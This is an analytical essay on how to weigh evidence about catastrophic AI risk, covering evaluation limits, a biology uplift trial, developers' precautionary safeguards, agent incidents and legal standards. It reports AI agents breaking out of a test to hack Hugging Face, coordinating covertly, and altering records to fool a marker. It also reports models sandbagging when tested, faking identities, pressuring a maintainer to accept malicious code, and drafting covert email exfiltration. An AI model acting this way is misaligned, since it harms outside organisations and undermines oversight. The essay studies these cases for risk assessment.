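The 3/*n* bound accounts for chance but not for a poor testing method, and repeating the same test many times doesn't correct the method. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from cybersecurity. In one test, the model GPT-4 Turbo could exploit only 5 per cent of the flaws of a common type in software. Other researchers then gave the same model better *scaffolding*, the software and instructions that let it use tools and work through a problem in stages. With this, it exploited 71 per cent of the flaws on the first attempt and all of them when it could try several times.

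Barnett and Thiergart, who work at MIRI, conclude that tests can establish a lower bound on what a model can do but never an upper bound. This is too sweeping for very weak models, because no scaffolding will enable a model that can't write a coherent paragraph to do a virologist's work. The conclusion is much more persuasive for models that already succeed at parts of a dangerous task, because a new tool might supply the missing parts.

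To show that attackers can't use a model for some purpose, testers need to find only what the attackers could get it to do, not everything it can do. Developers have an advantage over outsiders who use the model through a website, because they can remove its refusals and train it further on the dangerous task. That advantage disappears if someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them. Anyone who claims to have ruled out misuse should therefore specify which attackers the claim covers and what access they have.

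The exception doesn't help if the danger comes from the model acting on its own, because a model might recognise that it is being tested and deliberately do badly. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) discusses this problem in its assessment of biological and other weapons. The blogger thezvi writes in a review of that report, *Gemini 4 Argon*, that the model recognises tests much more often than its predecessor did, and that the evidence is mixed on how much this affects the results. Running more trials doesn't solve this, because a model that recognises one test may recognise them all.

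A rule-out claim also goes out of date. Developers hope that a weaker *precursor* ability will appear before a dangerous one and give them time to prepare. Barnett and Thiergart object that the gap may be shorter than developers expect, or the two abilities may appear together. For example, the first model that can reliably exploit known software flaws might also discover new ones. The chance of such a mistake in the reasoning may matter far more than the calculated bound, as with the safety arguments for particle colliders.

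### Novices in a biology laboratory

Written tests of biology can't show whether a chatbot would help a beginner at a laboratory bench. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial designed to test this. The researchers recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that model how a scientist would build a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that carries a gene for a fluorescent protein.

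All the participants could use the internet, and 77 of them, chosen at random, could also use the leading chatbots from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced each one.

| Result | With chatbots | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
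| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, among those who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The group with chatbots did slightly worse on the main measure, but so few people finished that chance could easily explain the difference. The 95 per cent interval for the ratio of their success rate to the other group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the chatbots might have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

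Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the chatbot group would finish. The internet group's actual rate was much lower, which left the trial with only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Citing the trial as proof that chatbots don't help is therefore an argument from ignorance.

The researchers also combined the results of all five tasks in the trial, which included measuring out liquids and quantifying RNA. They estimated that chatbots make a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability of some benefit at 86 per cent. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than one planned in advance. Other results also suggest a benefit. The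 chatbot group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, though not at the end.

The participants' experience suggests why the benefit was small. The chatbots often gave them wrong DNA sequences, and novices can't easily spot such errors. Both groups said YouTube helped them more than any single chatbot, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone. People who used the chatbots more were no more likely to grow cells successfully.

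These results are good evidence against the claim that the chatbots of mid-2025 made a typical novice ten times as likely to succeed at such tasks. They don't exclude the danger that worries people, for several reasons:

- **Later models.** A model that reliably gives correct DNA sequences would remove one of the main obstacles. Hong and colleagues note that newer systems specialised in biology already make fewer such errors.
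- **Other users.** Seven outside experts who tested ChatGPT agent for OpenAI thought it would be particularly useful to graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience.
- **Rare successes.** A small average uplift can still matter. If 1,000 people a year tried to make a weapon, each with a 1-in-10,000 chance of success, an uplift of 1.4 would raise the expected number of successes from 0.10 to 0.14 a year.

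The trial can't confirm the danger either. The laboratory supplied the equipment and materials, and the participants did the tasks separately instead of carrying out one project from start to finish. An attacker would have to obtain the materials and then make a pathogen that spreads. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. The trial is equally weak evidence for the hopeful claim that chatbots will soon train beginners to do useful medical research.

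### Three precautions taken without proof

The chatbots in the trial included Claude Opus 4 and, from August, GPT-5. Their developers had already decided to treat both as possibly dangerous in biology, although neither company had shown that its model was. Anthropic decided this in May 2025, and OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent in July. A year later, OpenAI faced the same question about cyberattacks with a model called Astra. The table summarises what each company knew and how it assigned the burden of proof.

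| Model and date | What the developer knew | Burden of proof |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | It had not determined whether the model needed stronger safeguards | Safeguards apply unless Anthropic can show that the model is far enough below the threshold |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | It had no definitive evidence that the model crossed the threshold | OpenAI applied the safeguards without requiring proof of danger |
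| Astra, 7 August 2026 | It could not rule out that the model crossed the threshold | Internal work had to meet stricter security requirements or stop |
| Astra, 1 September 2026 | It believed that the model crossed the threshold | OpenAI had to be satisfied with the safeguards before release |

Claude Opus 4 was the first model that Anthropic released under *AI Safety Level 3* (ASL-3), a set of protections against weapons misuse and theft of the model's weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began preparing these protections before any of its models needed them. Under its policy at the time, a model needed ASL-3 if it reached the threshold for dangerous capabilities, or if Anthropic had not yet determined that it was far enough below. A model therefore needed the same protections whether Anthropic found the danger or only failed to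 rule it out. Anthropic had ruled it out for its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, it couldn't do so for Opus 4.

The precautions were limited. Anthropic added filters that block a narrow range of requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also added more than 100 security controls, one of which limits how fast data can leave its systems, making it harder to copy something as large as a model's weights unnoticed. The filters needed a moderate amount of extra computing power and would sometimes block a harmless question. Anthropic said it might remove the protections if it later found that the model hadn't crossed the threshold.

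Such limited precautions can be worth taking even if an attack is unlikely. "We cannot rule it out" was therefore a reasonable basis for the filters but would have been a poor one for a permanent ban.

OpenAI's threshold for a "High" rating was worded as a positive finding that a model could meaningfully help a novice. The company said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this, but rated it "High" anyway. Its earlier models were already close to the threshold, and OpenAI argued that a series of improvements can carry a model across even if each one looks minor. This is a good argument, because a company that demanded proof that each new model was much more dangerous than the last might never act.

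The evidence was mixed. Outside experts found that the model could reduce days of research to minutes, but that its mistakes could set a partly trained attacker back by months. Another group of experts found that it gave no significant help in designing new biological threats beyond what existing sources provide. An OpenAI staff member quoted in Fortune (2025) said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without comprehensive safeguards. OpenAI gave the same reason when it rated GPT-5's reasoning model "High" the following month.

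In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security organisation, praised the decision as the kind of precaution that new technologies need. A more critical review, *ChatGPT Agent*, objected that OpenAI's standard for securing such a model was so vague that outsiders couldn't tell whether the company had met it. A company may be wise to act before it has proof, but a "High" rating protects people only if it leads to safeguards that work.

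OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said that the company could not rule out a "Critical" cybersecurity rating for Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI gives a model this rating if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. The company paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all the model's uses as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards.

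Twenty-five days later, OpenAI replaced "cannot rule out" with a claim that the model had the ability. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100 per cent on a public test of exploiting known flaws, but it might have seen the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, the model discovered and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate tests by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system. Such demonstrations are much easier to interpret than a test that finds no sign of the ability. Even a rare success shows that the model has the ability, and better testing could not later show that it lacked it.

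OpenAI then had to decide whether its safeguards were good enough. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of test requests designed to get around its safeguards, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor. If each new attempt independently had an 8.5 per cent chance of getting past the refusals, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore added other layers, including filters, monitoring and restricted access to the most advanced cyber abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that these could also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

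In Astra's case, a company took precautions against a danger it could not exclude, then found that the model did have the dangerous ability. That supports acting early, but one case can't show how often such suspicions prove right. Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent would still belong among the cases where, in Hansen and Tickner's phrase, the jury is out. OpenAI also judged its own model, and announcing that a product is dangerously capable can be good publicity, as Nordmann and Rip observed of nanotechnology's promoters. The best check on both kinds of bias is to have outside testers who can repeat the experiments.

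All three decisions rested on more than mere possibility. Anthropic and OpenAI had tested their models at length, had specific thresholds in mind, and had seen results close enough to those thresholds to worry them.

### When nothing can be ruled out

Developers have since found it harder to rule dangers out. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but qualified its confidence in that finding. In October, according to thezvi, Google's summary of its safety tests showed that the company could not rule out Gemini 4 Argon having crossed several of its thresholds. If developers say this about every new model, it will no longer help anyone tell which models are more dangerous. Developers will then need either harder tests or good evidence that their safeguards work.

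OpenAI has moved towards the second approach. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company now uses *safety cases*, structured arguments that a system is safe. It also says a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use and from there to the public. OpenAI held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. This approach puts the burden of proof on the developer at every stage. How heavy that burden is depends on who judges the evidence. OpenAI's reviews are mainly internal, with oversight from a committee of its foundation's board.

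A safety case that relies on filters and monitoring is little use for a model whose weights anyone can download, since users can run the model without those protections. In December 2026, the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which normally publishes its weights, set conditions for doing so (TechNode, *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights*, 2026). According to the Chinese news site Guancha's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), DeepSeek would test each model without filters or monitoring for four dangers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control, and then compare the results with those of other developers' models.

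| Level | How the model compares in a given area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best model whose weights are already public | Routine assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above that model, but below the leading models of any kind | Further analysis against specific "red lines" |
| L3 | Equal to or above the leading models | No release unless the analysis shows an adequate safety margin |

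The first level applies the test of alternative causes, since attackers can already download a better model. At the third level, DeepSeek would have to show that release was safe, and failing to find danger would not be enough. It is sensible to put the heaviest burden here, because nobody can recall published weights if a later tool reveals an ability the tests missed.

A comparison with other models can't show how dangerous any of them is. If the best public model could already help someone make a weapon, a slightly weaker one might too and would still qualify for the first level. It is also unclear whether DeepSeek will apply the policy. The document appeared on 3 December, and Guancha noticed the next day that it was no longer on the company's website.

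## What AI incidents prove about what is possible

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of a real company, Hugging Face, though nobody had told them to. Until then, people could only argue that AI agents might do something like this. This one case shows that they can, but not how often they will, how much damage they could do, or whether a larger attack is possible. Likewise, if an AI-designed drug cured one patient, that would show that such drugs can work, but not that they usually do.

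### The attack on Hugging Face

An *agent* is an AI model that carries out a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser. The agents in this case were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a piece of software through a particular flaw. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, but it intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, had no part in the test.

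Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI published a technical report, and three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI, published what they had learned in six days at OpenAI's offices (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The main events were these:

- **May:** During training, agents began leaving each other messages on an internal server, and some reached the internet.
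- **26 June to 6 July:** Agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator access to the server. OpenAI took it offline after an outage and replaced it.
- **7 and 8 July:** OpenAI resumed the tests with tens of thousands of agents. Some soon found a new way to exchange messages.
- **11 to 13 July:** Agents broke into Hugging Face and copied private code and data. Hugging Face then cut off their access.
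- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced the break-in.
- **19 to 21 July:** An alert about agents in OpenAI's own network led the company to discover its part in the attack, which it then made public.

About 1,200 agents used the main message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. According to Wijk and colleagues, most were looking for information about how the test would be marked. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. They had worked out how to produce the right answers anyway, but expected a marker to read their records and disqualify them for cheating. As far as the researchers could tell, OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone.

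### What the attack settled

An incident proves only that what happened was possible under the conditions in which it happened. The attack therefore settled some claims about AI agents but not others.

| Claim | What the July attack showed |
|---|---|
| Agents can attack a real company without instructions to do so | Established |
| Hundreds of agents can coordinate through a channel that nobody gave them | Established |
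| Agents can continue after noting that an action is outside their task | Established by their written reasoning |
| Agents can do this for days before their developer notices | Established |
| Agents will try to hide from the people in charge | Little evidence, since their attempts to alter records were aimed at an automated marker |
| Agents can keep control of systems after people try to remove them for good | Not established |
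| Agents can cause a worldwide catastrophe | Not established |

The phrase "loss of control" can obscure which claims the attack settled. In Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell says that such events are already happening, and cites this one. The phrase fairly describes several days in July when OpenAI didn't know what its agents were doing. But the company stopped the test once it had made the connection, and by 25 July it had stopped all use of the model mainly responsible. Those who warn that humanity could lose control of AI usually mean that people would try to stop it and never succeed.

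An incident can still raise our estimate of how likely a larger disaster is. Suppose a catastrophe requires agents to escape from a test, attack outside companies, resist removal for months and then do enormous damage, and that we had given these steps probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2, each given the earlier ones. Multiplying them gives the catastrophe a probability of 0.5 per cent. If an incident shows that we can take the first two steps as given, the probability rises to 2 per cent. Nearly all the remaining doubt concerns the last two steps, which the incident didn't test. We might raise those figures too if the agents turned out to be more capable than we had thought, but that would take a separate argument.

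Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went further, warning in a quote published in IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet. This is a forecast about more capable agents and how well people will defend against them. The July attack makes the forecast more plausible but doesn't prove it.

The same article describes a much weaker inference. After computer failures at Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration and several other organisations in November, the US homeland security secretary passed on a suggestion that superintelligence might be responsible. Investigators traced the failures to ordinary causes, including a router installation and a software bug. AI agents can break into computers, but that is no reason to blame them for a failure that nobody has linked to them.

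An event that was possible in July may also be impossible now. OpenAI took the server that the agents had used out of its research environment, so the agents couldn't repeat exactly the same attack. But they had found several previously unknown flaws, and a more capable model might well find others.

### Seven hundred out of how many?

The share of all agents that joined the attack is a poor guide to what an agent does once it meets others that are planning one. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and 700 joined the attack. If the total was 30,000, that is about 2 per cent, but most of the 30,000 never used the message board. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and more than 90 per cent of those joined.

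We can't tell from either figure how often to expect another attack. The agents were copies of two models, and they read the same messages. When one found a way in, hundreds of others stopped what they were doing and followed. The attack was therefore much closer to one event than to 700 independent ones. To estimate how often such events happen, we would need to know how many similar tests ended without one, and neither report includes that number.

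### Ten runs out of 122

For a second incident that month, the total number of runs is known. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran seven models on simulated computer networks a total of 122 times. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real harm.

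Ten out of 122 is 8.2 per cent, but chance could have made this figure higher or lower than the true rate. If the true rate is *p*, about 95 per cent of results should fall within 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/122) of it. The observed 8.2 per cent is within that distance of every *p* from about 4.5 to 14.4 per cent, so any of these true rates would make it unsurprising. The table applies the same method to each group of models.

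| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11.4–35.2% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5–14.5% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8.0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5–14.4% |

The overall rate depends heavily on which models AISI ran most often. If it had tested only Mythos 5, the rate might have been 21 per cent. The intervals are also too narrow, because they assume the runs were independent. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind.

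More importantly, AISI measured the 8.2 per cent rate under conditions unlike ordinary use. It had deliberately switched off the filters that block hacking and given the agents open internet access. The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made it look impossible to complete within the rules. Somebody who asks a chatbot to plan a holiday creates none of these conditions. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely the behaviour is elsewhere, only that it was "possible, sustained, and new".

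The rate in ordinary use is probably far lower. In preliminary experiments after the July attack, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could make its models over 100 times less likely to break into systems during ExploitGym. Even if the rate were 0.08 per cent instead of 8.2 per cent, a million comparable hacking tasks would lead to about 800 runs with unsanctioned actions.

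### Incidents with the same cause

Several incidents may be evidence of a single problem. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as a solved one to come up there. OpenAI calls the attack an "outlier scenario" caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents.

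If so, companies might prevent many such incidents by repairing their tests. But in some of AISI's runs, agents behaved this way even though they had the information to solve the task properly. People also set impossible tasks by accident in everyday work. The trouble at OpenAI began on 8 May, when an agent that had been asked to complete a spreadsheet couldn't open the linked files and tried to break through to the internet to get them.

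Disabled safeguards are another shared cause, but a later case suggests that such incidents can also happen with safeguards on. On 20 October, the company Trajectory Labs told about 40 agents never to give up and asked them for the official answers to mathematics problems that didn't exist. Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent* reports that the agents, running on Google's Gemini 4 Argon with its built-in safeguards on, tried to break into the website of Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the mathematics test. Some pretended to be Epoch's staff. Epoch hasn't independently confirmed which model was involved.

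This is good evidence that built-in safeguards don't always prevent such behaviour, but poor evidence of what the model would do for an ordinary customer, because the researchers chose an impossible task and an instruction that encouraged persistence. Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini* reports that Trajectory Labs admitted it should have asked Epoch's permission and added protections of its own.

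### What the public record leaves out

The public learns of an incident only if somebody notices it, recognises what it is and decides to disclose it. Hugging Face announced that it had been broken into before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. If the agents had attacked a company with weaker security, the attack might still be unknown.

The newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026) cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour by late September. This shows that the published cases are a small selection, but the rate is again unknown without the total number of runs. Thirty thousand episodes would be 1 per cent of 3 million runs, or 0.001 per cent of 3 billion. Many of the unpublished episodes may also be trivial, since companies have more reason to publish a dramatic case than a dull one.

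Companies also searched much harder after July. If a company checks ten times as many old records and finds ten times as many incidents, its models haven't necessarily become worse. To measure a trend, it would have to search the same share of records in the same way each month. OpenAI did something like this for one training run that contributed to the model behind the attack, and found that agents probed systems outside their tasks more often as training went on. That is better evidence of a growing problem than a rising number of news stories.

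Even the best-documented case has gaps. OpenAI chose the period that Wijk and colleagues could investigate. Their remit did not cover whether the attack was part of a wider pattern or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They found that it made mistakes and described the agents too charitably. These limitations make the finer claims about the agents' motives less certain, but they cast little doubt on whether the attack happened, because Hugging Face's own investigation found traces of the same agents.

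### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't. Near misses are useful because they are more common than disasters, but people can read the same event as a warning or a reassurance. Several space shuttles landed safely with damaged seals before *Challenger* exploded. The damage showed that the seals weren't working as designed, but managers took the safe landings as a sign that the shuttle could tolerate such damage.

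How often harm occurs depends on both how often something dangerous begins and how often the defences fail. If agents try to plant malicious code 200 times a year and human reviewers catch 99 per cent of the attempts, two will get through. A near miss is evidence that attempts occur, but a single catch is very weak evidence of how reliable the reviewers are. The maintainer in AISI's case stopped the one serious attempt he or she faced, but a reviewer who catches only half of such attempts would have had a 50 per cent chance of stopping it too.

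Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several near misses at OpenAI before the attack on Hugging Face. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity, which they traced to agents taking ExploitGym. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. This looks like a bad mistake now, and OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. To judge how bad it was at the time, we would also need to know how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless.

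A more recent near miss is harder to interpret. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written programs to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but had never run them. Unless we learn why the agent didn't run them, we can't tell whether a safeguard worked or OpenAI was lucky.

### Early warning or contained failure?

People who see these incidents as early signs of something worse can point out that the agents got deep into another company's systems while only trying to pass a test, with no plan to gain power. AISI adds that in several of its cases, the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on an alert human. More capable agents might succeed in similar cases.

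Others see the incidents as failures that people contained and learned from. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn't know existed*, by a manager at a security company, argues that it was better to discover these weaknesses during tests than in a criminal campaign. A Hugging Face employee quoted by Fortune (2026) said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. Hugging Face shut the agents out within about two days, and OpenAI rebuilt the systems the agents had compromised.

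Both readings fit the outcome, but the details give less support to the claim that recovery worked. Most of the agents on the message board stopped early on 12 July, the day before Hugging Face cut off access, and Wijk and colleagues don't know why. So the attack was already fading when the defenders ended it. OpenAI had also tried to recover once before, by wiping the first message board on 6 July, but agents built another within about two days. By late September, according to Parekh, OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models for the second time since July.

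The recovery after 20 July was more thorough, but it succeeded against agents that had made little effort to hide from people. We don't know how well it would work against agents that tried to hide. Companies could find out more by staging harmless break-outs without warning their security teams, instructing some of the agents to avoid detection, and recording how many break-outs the teams catch and how quickly. If the teams caught all of the first 50, the true share that escapes notice could still be as high as 6 per cent, but the claim that recovery works would at least rest on a known number of trials.

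## How law and regulators treat hypothetical risks

Regulators often must decide how to treat a new technology before it has caused any incident. Courts in Europe and the United States, and the tribunals that settle trade disputes, generally let regulators act without proof of harm but not on speculation alone, though they differ considerably on how much evidence is enough. Recent AI laws partly avoid this problem because they mostly require developers to look for dangers and report them, which is much easier to justify than a ban.

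### Antibiotics in animal feed

The precautionary principle is part of European Union law, but the treaties don't define it. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) explains when EU institutions should use it. The principle applies when someone has identified a possible harm and scientists, after evaluating it as fully as they can, find the evidence too thin or inconclusive to show how large the risk is. If their evaluation gives reasonable grounds for concern, politicians decide whether the risk is acceptable. They may decide to do nothing, and any measure they take should not aim at zero risk.

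The EU's Court of First Instance applied the principle in 2002, in a case that Pfizer brought. Farmers used to give animals antibiotics to make them grow faster. In December 1998, the EU banned four of these drugs, including virginiamycin, which only Pfizer made. Regulators feared that bacteria in animals would become resistant and pass the resistance to bacteria in people, and that related medicines would then stop working.

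*The Precautionary Principle* (Segnana, 2002) describes mixed evidence. Danish scientists had warned that resistance could spread, although doctors in Denmark didn't yet use this class of drug. The EU's scientific committee replied that there was no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, and that a full assessment would require measuring how much resistance came from livestock. An experiment on live rats then gave new evidence that resistance could pass to humans, but the committee said the experiment added nothing new.

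The court ruled against Pfizer, though it said that regulators may not take "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture". They don't need conclusive proof, because waiting for the harm to appear would defeat the purpose of precaution. They may also disagree with their own committee if they give reasons of at least equal scientific quality. The court also noted that antibiotic resistance is virtually irreversible.

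The regulators therefore had to show more than a bare possibility, but they did not have to estimate how many patients would die. They had a mechanism and some evidence that the mechanism operated. The ban also cost fairly little, since making pigs grow faster is worth much less than keeping antibiotics effective.

EU judges have also checked whether regulators considered the costs of a precaution. In 2018 the same court, by then renamed the General Court, upheld restrictions on three insecticides because of the risks to bees. It largely struck down similar restrictions on a fourth, fipronil, because the Commission had imposed them without first assessing their impact, according to the General Court of the European Union's *The General Court confirms the validity of the restrictions* (2018). Bayer appealed against the decision to uphold restrictions, and the Court of Justice dismissed the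 appeal in 2021.

### Hormones in beef

Trade law requires a closer link between the evidence and the precaution, partly because a government can use a health scare as an excuse to keep out foreign goods. The EU banned beef from cattle treated with growth hormones, and the United States and Canada challenged the ban at the World Trade Organization. Its Appellate Body ruled against the EU in 1998.

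WTO rules require health measures to be based on a risk assessment. The Appellate Body held that the risk assessed can't be the theoretical uncertainty that always remains because science can never prove that a substance will never hurt anyone. If that uncertainty were enough, a country could ban any food.

The Appellate Body gave governments more latitude on other points. A risk assessment doesn't have to quantify the risk. A government may sometimes rely on the views of a minority of qualified scientists, and it may consider the risks from farmers misusing hormones as well as from using them as instructed.

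The EU lost because most of its evidence did not address the residues left in meat from treated cattle. It had studies showing that these hormones can cause cancer, but the studies that looked at such residues had found them safe if farmers used the hormones properly. For one of the six hormones, there was almost no evidence.

One expert, Dr Lucier, said that about 110,000 of every million women would get breast cancer, and estimated that one of those cases would come from eating meat from treated cattle. The Appellate Body remarked that this could mean up to 371 people in the EU, which then had 371 million inhabitants. (Since the estimate was about women, half that number would be closer.) But the Appellate Body gave the estimate little weight, because Lucier had not based it on his own research into residues in such meat. Forecasts of AI catastrophe have a similar weakness, because they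 too give a number without a study to support it.

The same trade agreement lets a country adopt a provisional measure when the evidence is insufficient, as long as it looks for better evidence and reviews the measure within a reasonable time. The EU had chosen not to rely on this exception.

### Benzene at work

American judges have sometimes required regulators to show more than a possible risk. Benzene, a common industrial chemical, causes leukaemia at high exposures. In 1978, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) lowered the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. It assumed that no exposure to a carcinogen is safe, so it chose the lowest level it thought industry could achieve.

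Industry groups sued, and the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the new limit in *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the *Benzene* decision. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that OSHA first had to show that exposure at the existing limit more likely than not posed a significant risk. According to ELR's summary of the case for lawyers, the court found the evidence of harm even at 10 parts per million "sketchy at best".

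Stevens gave two examples of what he meant by "significant". If a drink of chlorinated water has a 1-in-a-billion chance of causing a fatal cancer, the risk clearly isn't significant. If regularly breathing petrol vapour has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being fatal, a reasonable person might well think it is. The first example is less clear than it looks, because a risk that is trivial for one person on one occasion may still be worth regulating if many people take it every day. If 220 million Americans each drank four glasses a day, a risk of 1 in a billion per glass would kill about 320 people a year.

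The decision didn't require certainty. Stevens said that OSHA could use cautious assumptions, and risk protecting workers too much, as long as reputable scientific opinion supported those assumptions. Justice Thurgood Marshall objected in his dissent that workers would now bear the burden of medical uncertainty.

Both had a point. OSHA readopted the limit of 1 part per million in 1987, this time estimating that a working lifetime at 10 parts per million would cause about 95 extra deaths from leukaemia per 1,000 workers. Because of the court's demand, the rule now had a much better justification. But if the estimate was right, anyone who worked near the old limit in the meantime faced a very large risk.

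### Worst cases in environmental reviews

Regulators need less evidence when they only have to study a danger. American agencies must consider the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. A 1978 rule required them to include a worst-case analysis if important information was missing and they couldn't obtain it at a reasonable cost. In 1983, for example, a federal appeals court told the Army Corps of Engineers to consider what would happen if a supertanker lost its whole cargo of oil in Galveston Bay.

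Worst-case analysis is hard to limit because someone can always think of a worse case. In 1986, the Council on Environmental Quality replaced its rule requiring agencies to do this analysis. Agencies still had to consider unlikely catastrophes, but only if the analysis was "supported by credible scientific evidence" and "not based on pure conjecture". The Supreme Court accepted the change in 1989.

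The council withdrew all its rules on environmental reviews in 2025, including this one. It is still a good model because it treated improbability and lack of evidence as separate matters. Agencies had to analyze even unlikely catastrophes, as long as there was evidence for them and they weren't merely imaginable.

### Comparing the standards

| Case or rule | Not enough | Enough | What the regulator could or had to do |
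|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer (EU, 2002) | Conjecture that nobody has checked scientifically | Scientific support for the risk, even if inconclusive | Ban a product |
| Hormones (WTO, 1998) | Doubts that no study could remove, or studies of a different risk | An assessment of this risk that reasonably supports the measure | Restrict imports |
| Benzene (US, 1980) | An assumption that no exposure is safe | Evidence that a significant risk is more likely than not | Tighten a limit |
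| Environmental reviews (US, 1986) | Pure conjecture | Credible evidence of a possible catastrophe, even an unlikely one | Analyse the danger |

Each of these standards rejects an argument from mere possibility. The break-even calculation implies that a ban should usually require the strongest evidence and an analysis should require the weakest. The law doesn't follow this pattern consistently, since the EU could ban an antibiotic on less evidence than OSHA needed to tighten a limit. The judges were applying different laws, and European law left politicians more freedom to decide which risks are acceptable. The rulings are therefore useful for predicting what will survive in court, but not for deciding how much evidence a sensible regulator should want.

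The law can be just as strict about possible benefits. Since 1962, a company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States has had to provide "substantial evidence" that the drug works. The possibility that it could cure someone isn't enough, even if it is perfectly safe.

### What AI laws count as a risk

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, applies to developers of the largest AI models. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve at least one of three things:

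- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be a serious crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- a model that evades the control of its developer or user.

The law does not cover risks from information that people can already find elsewhere in a similar form. This exclusion is a legal version of Hansson's test of alternative causes.

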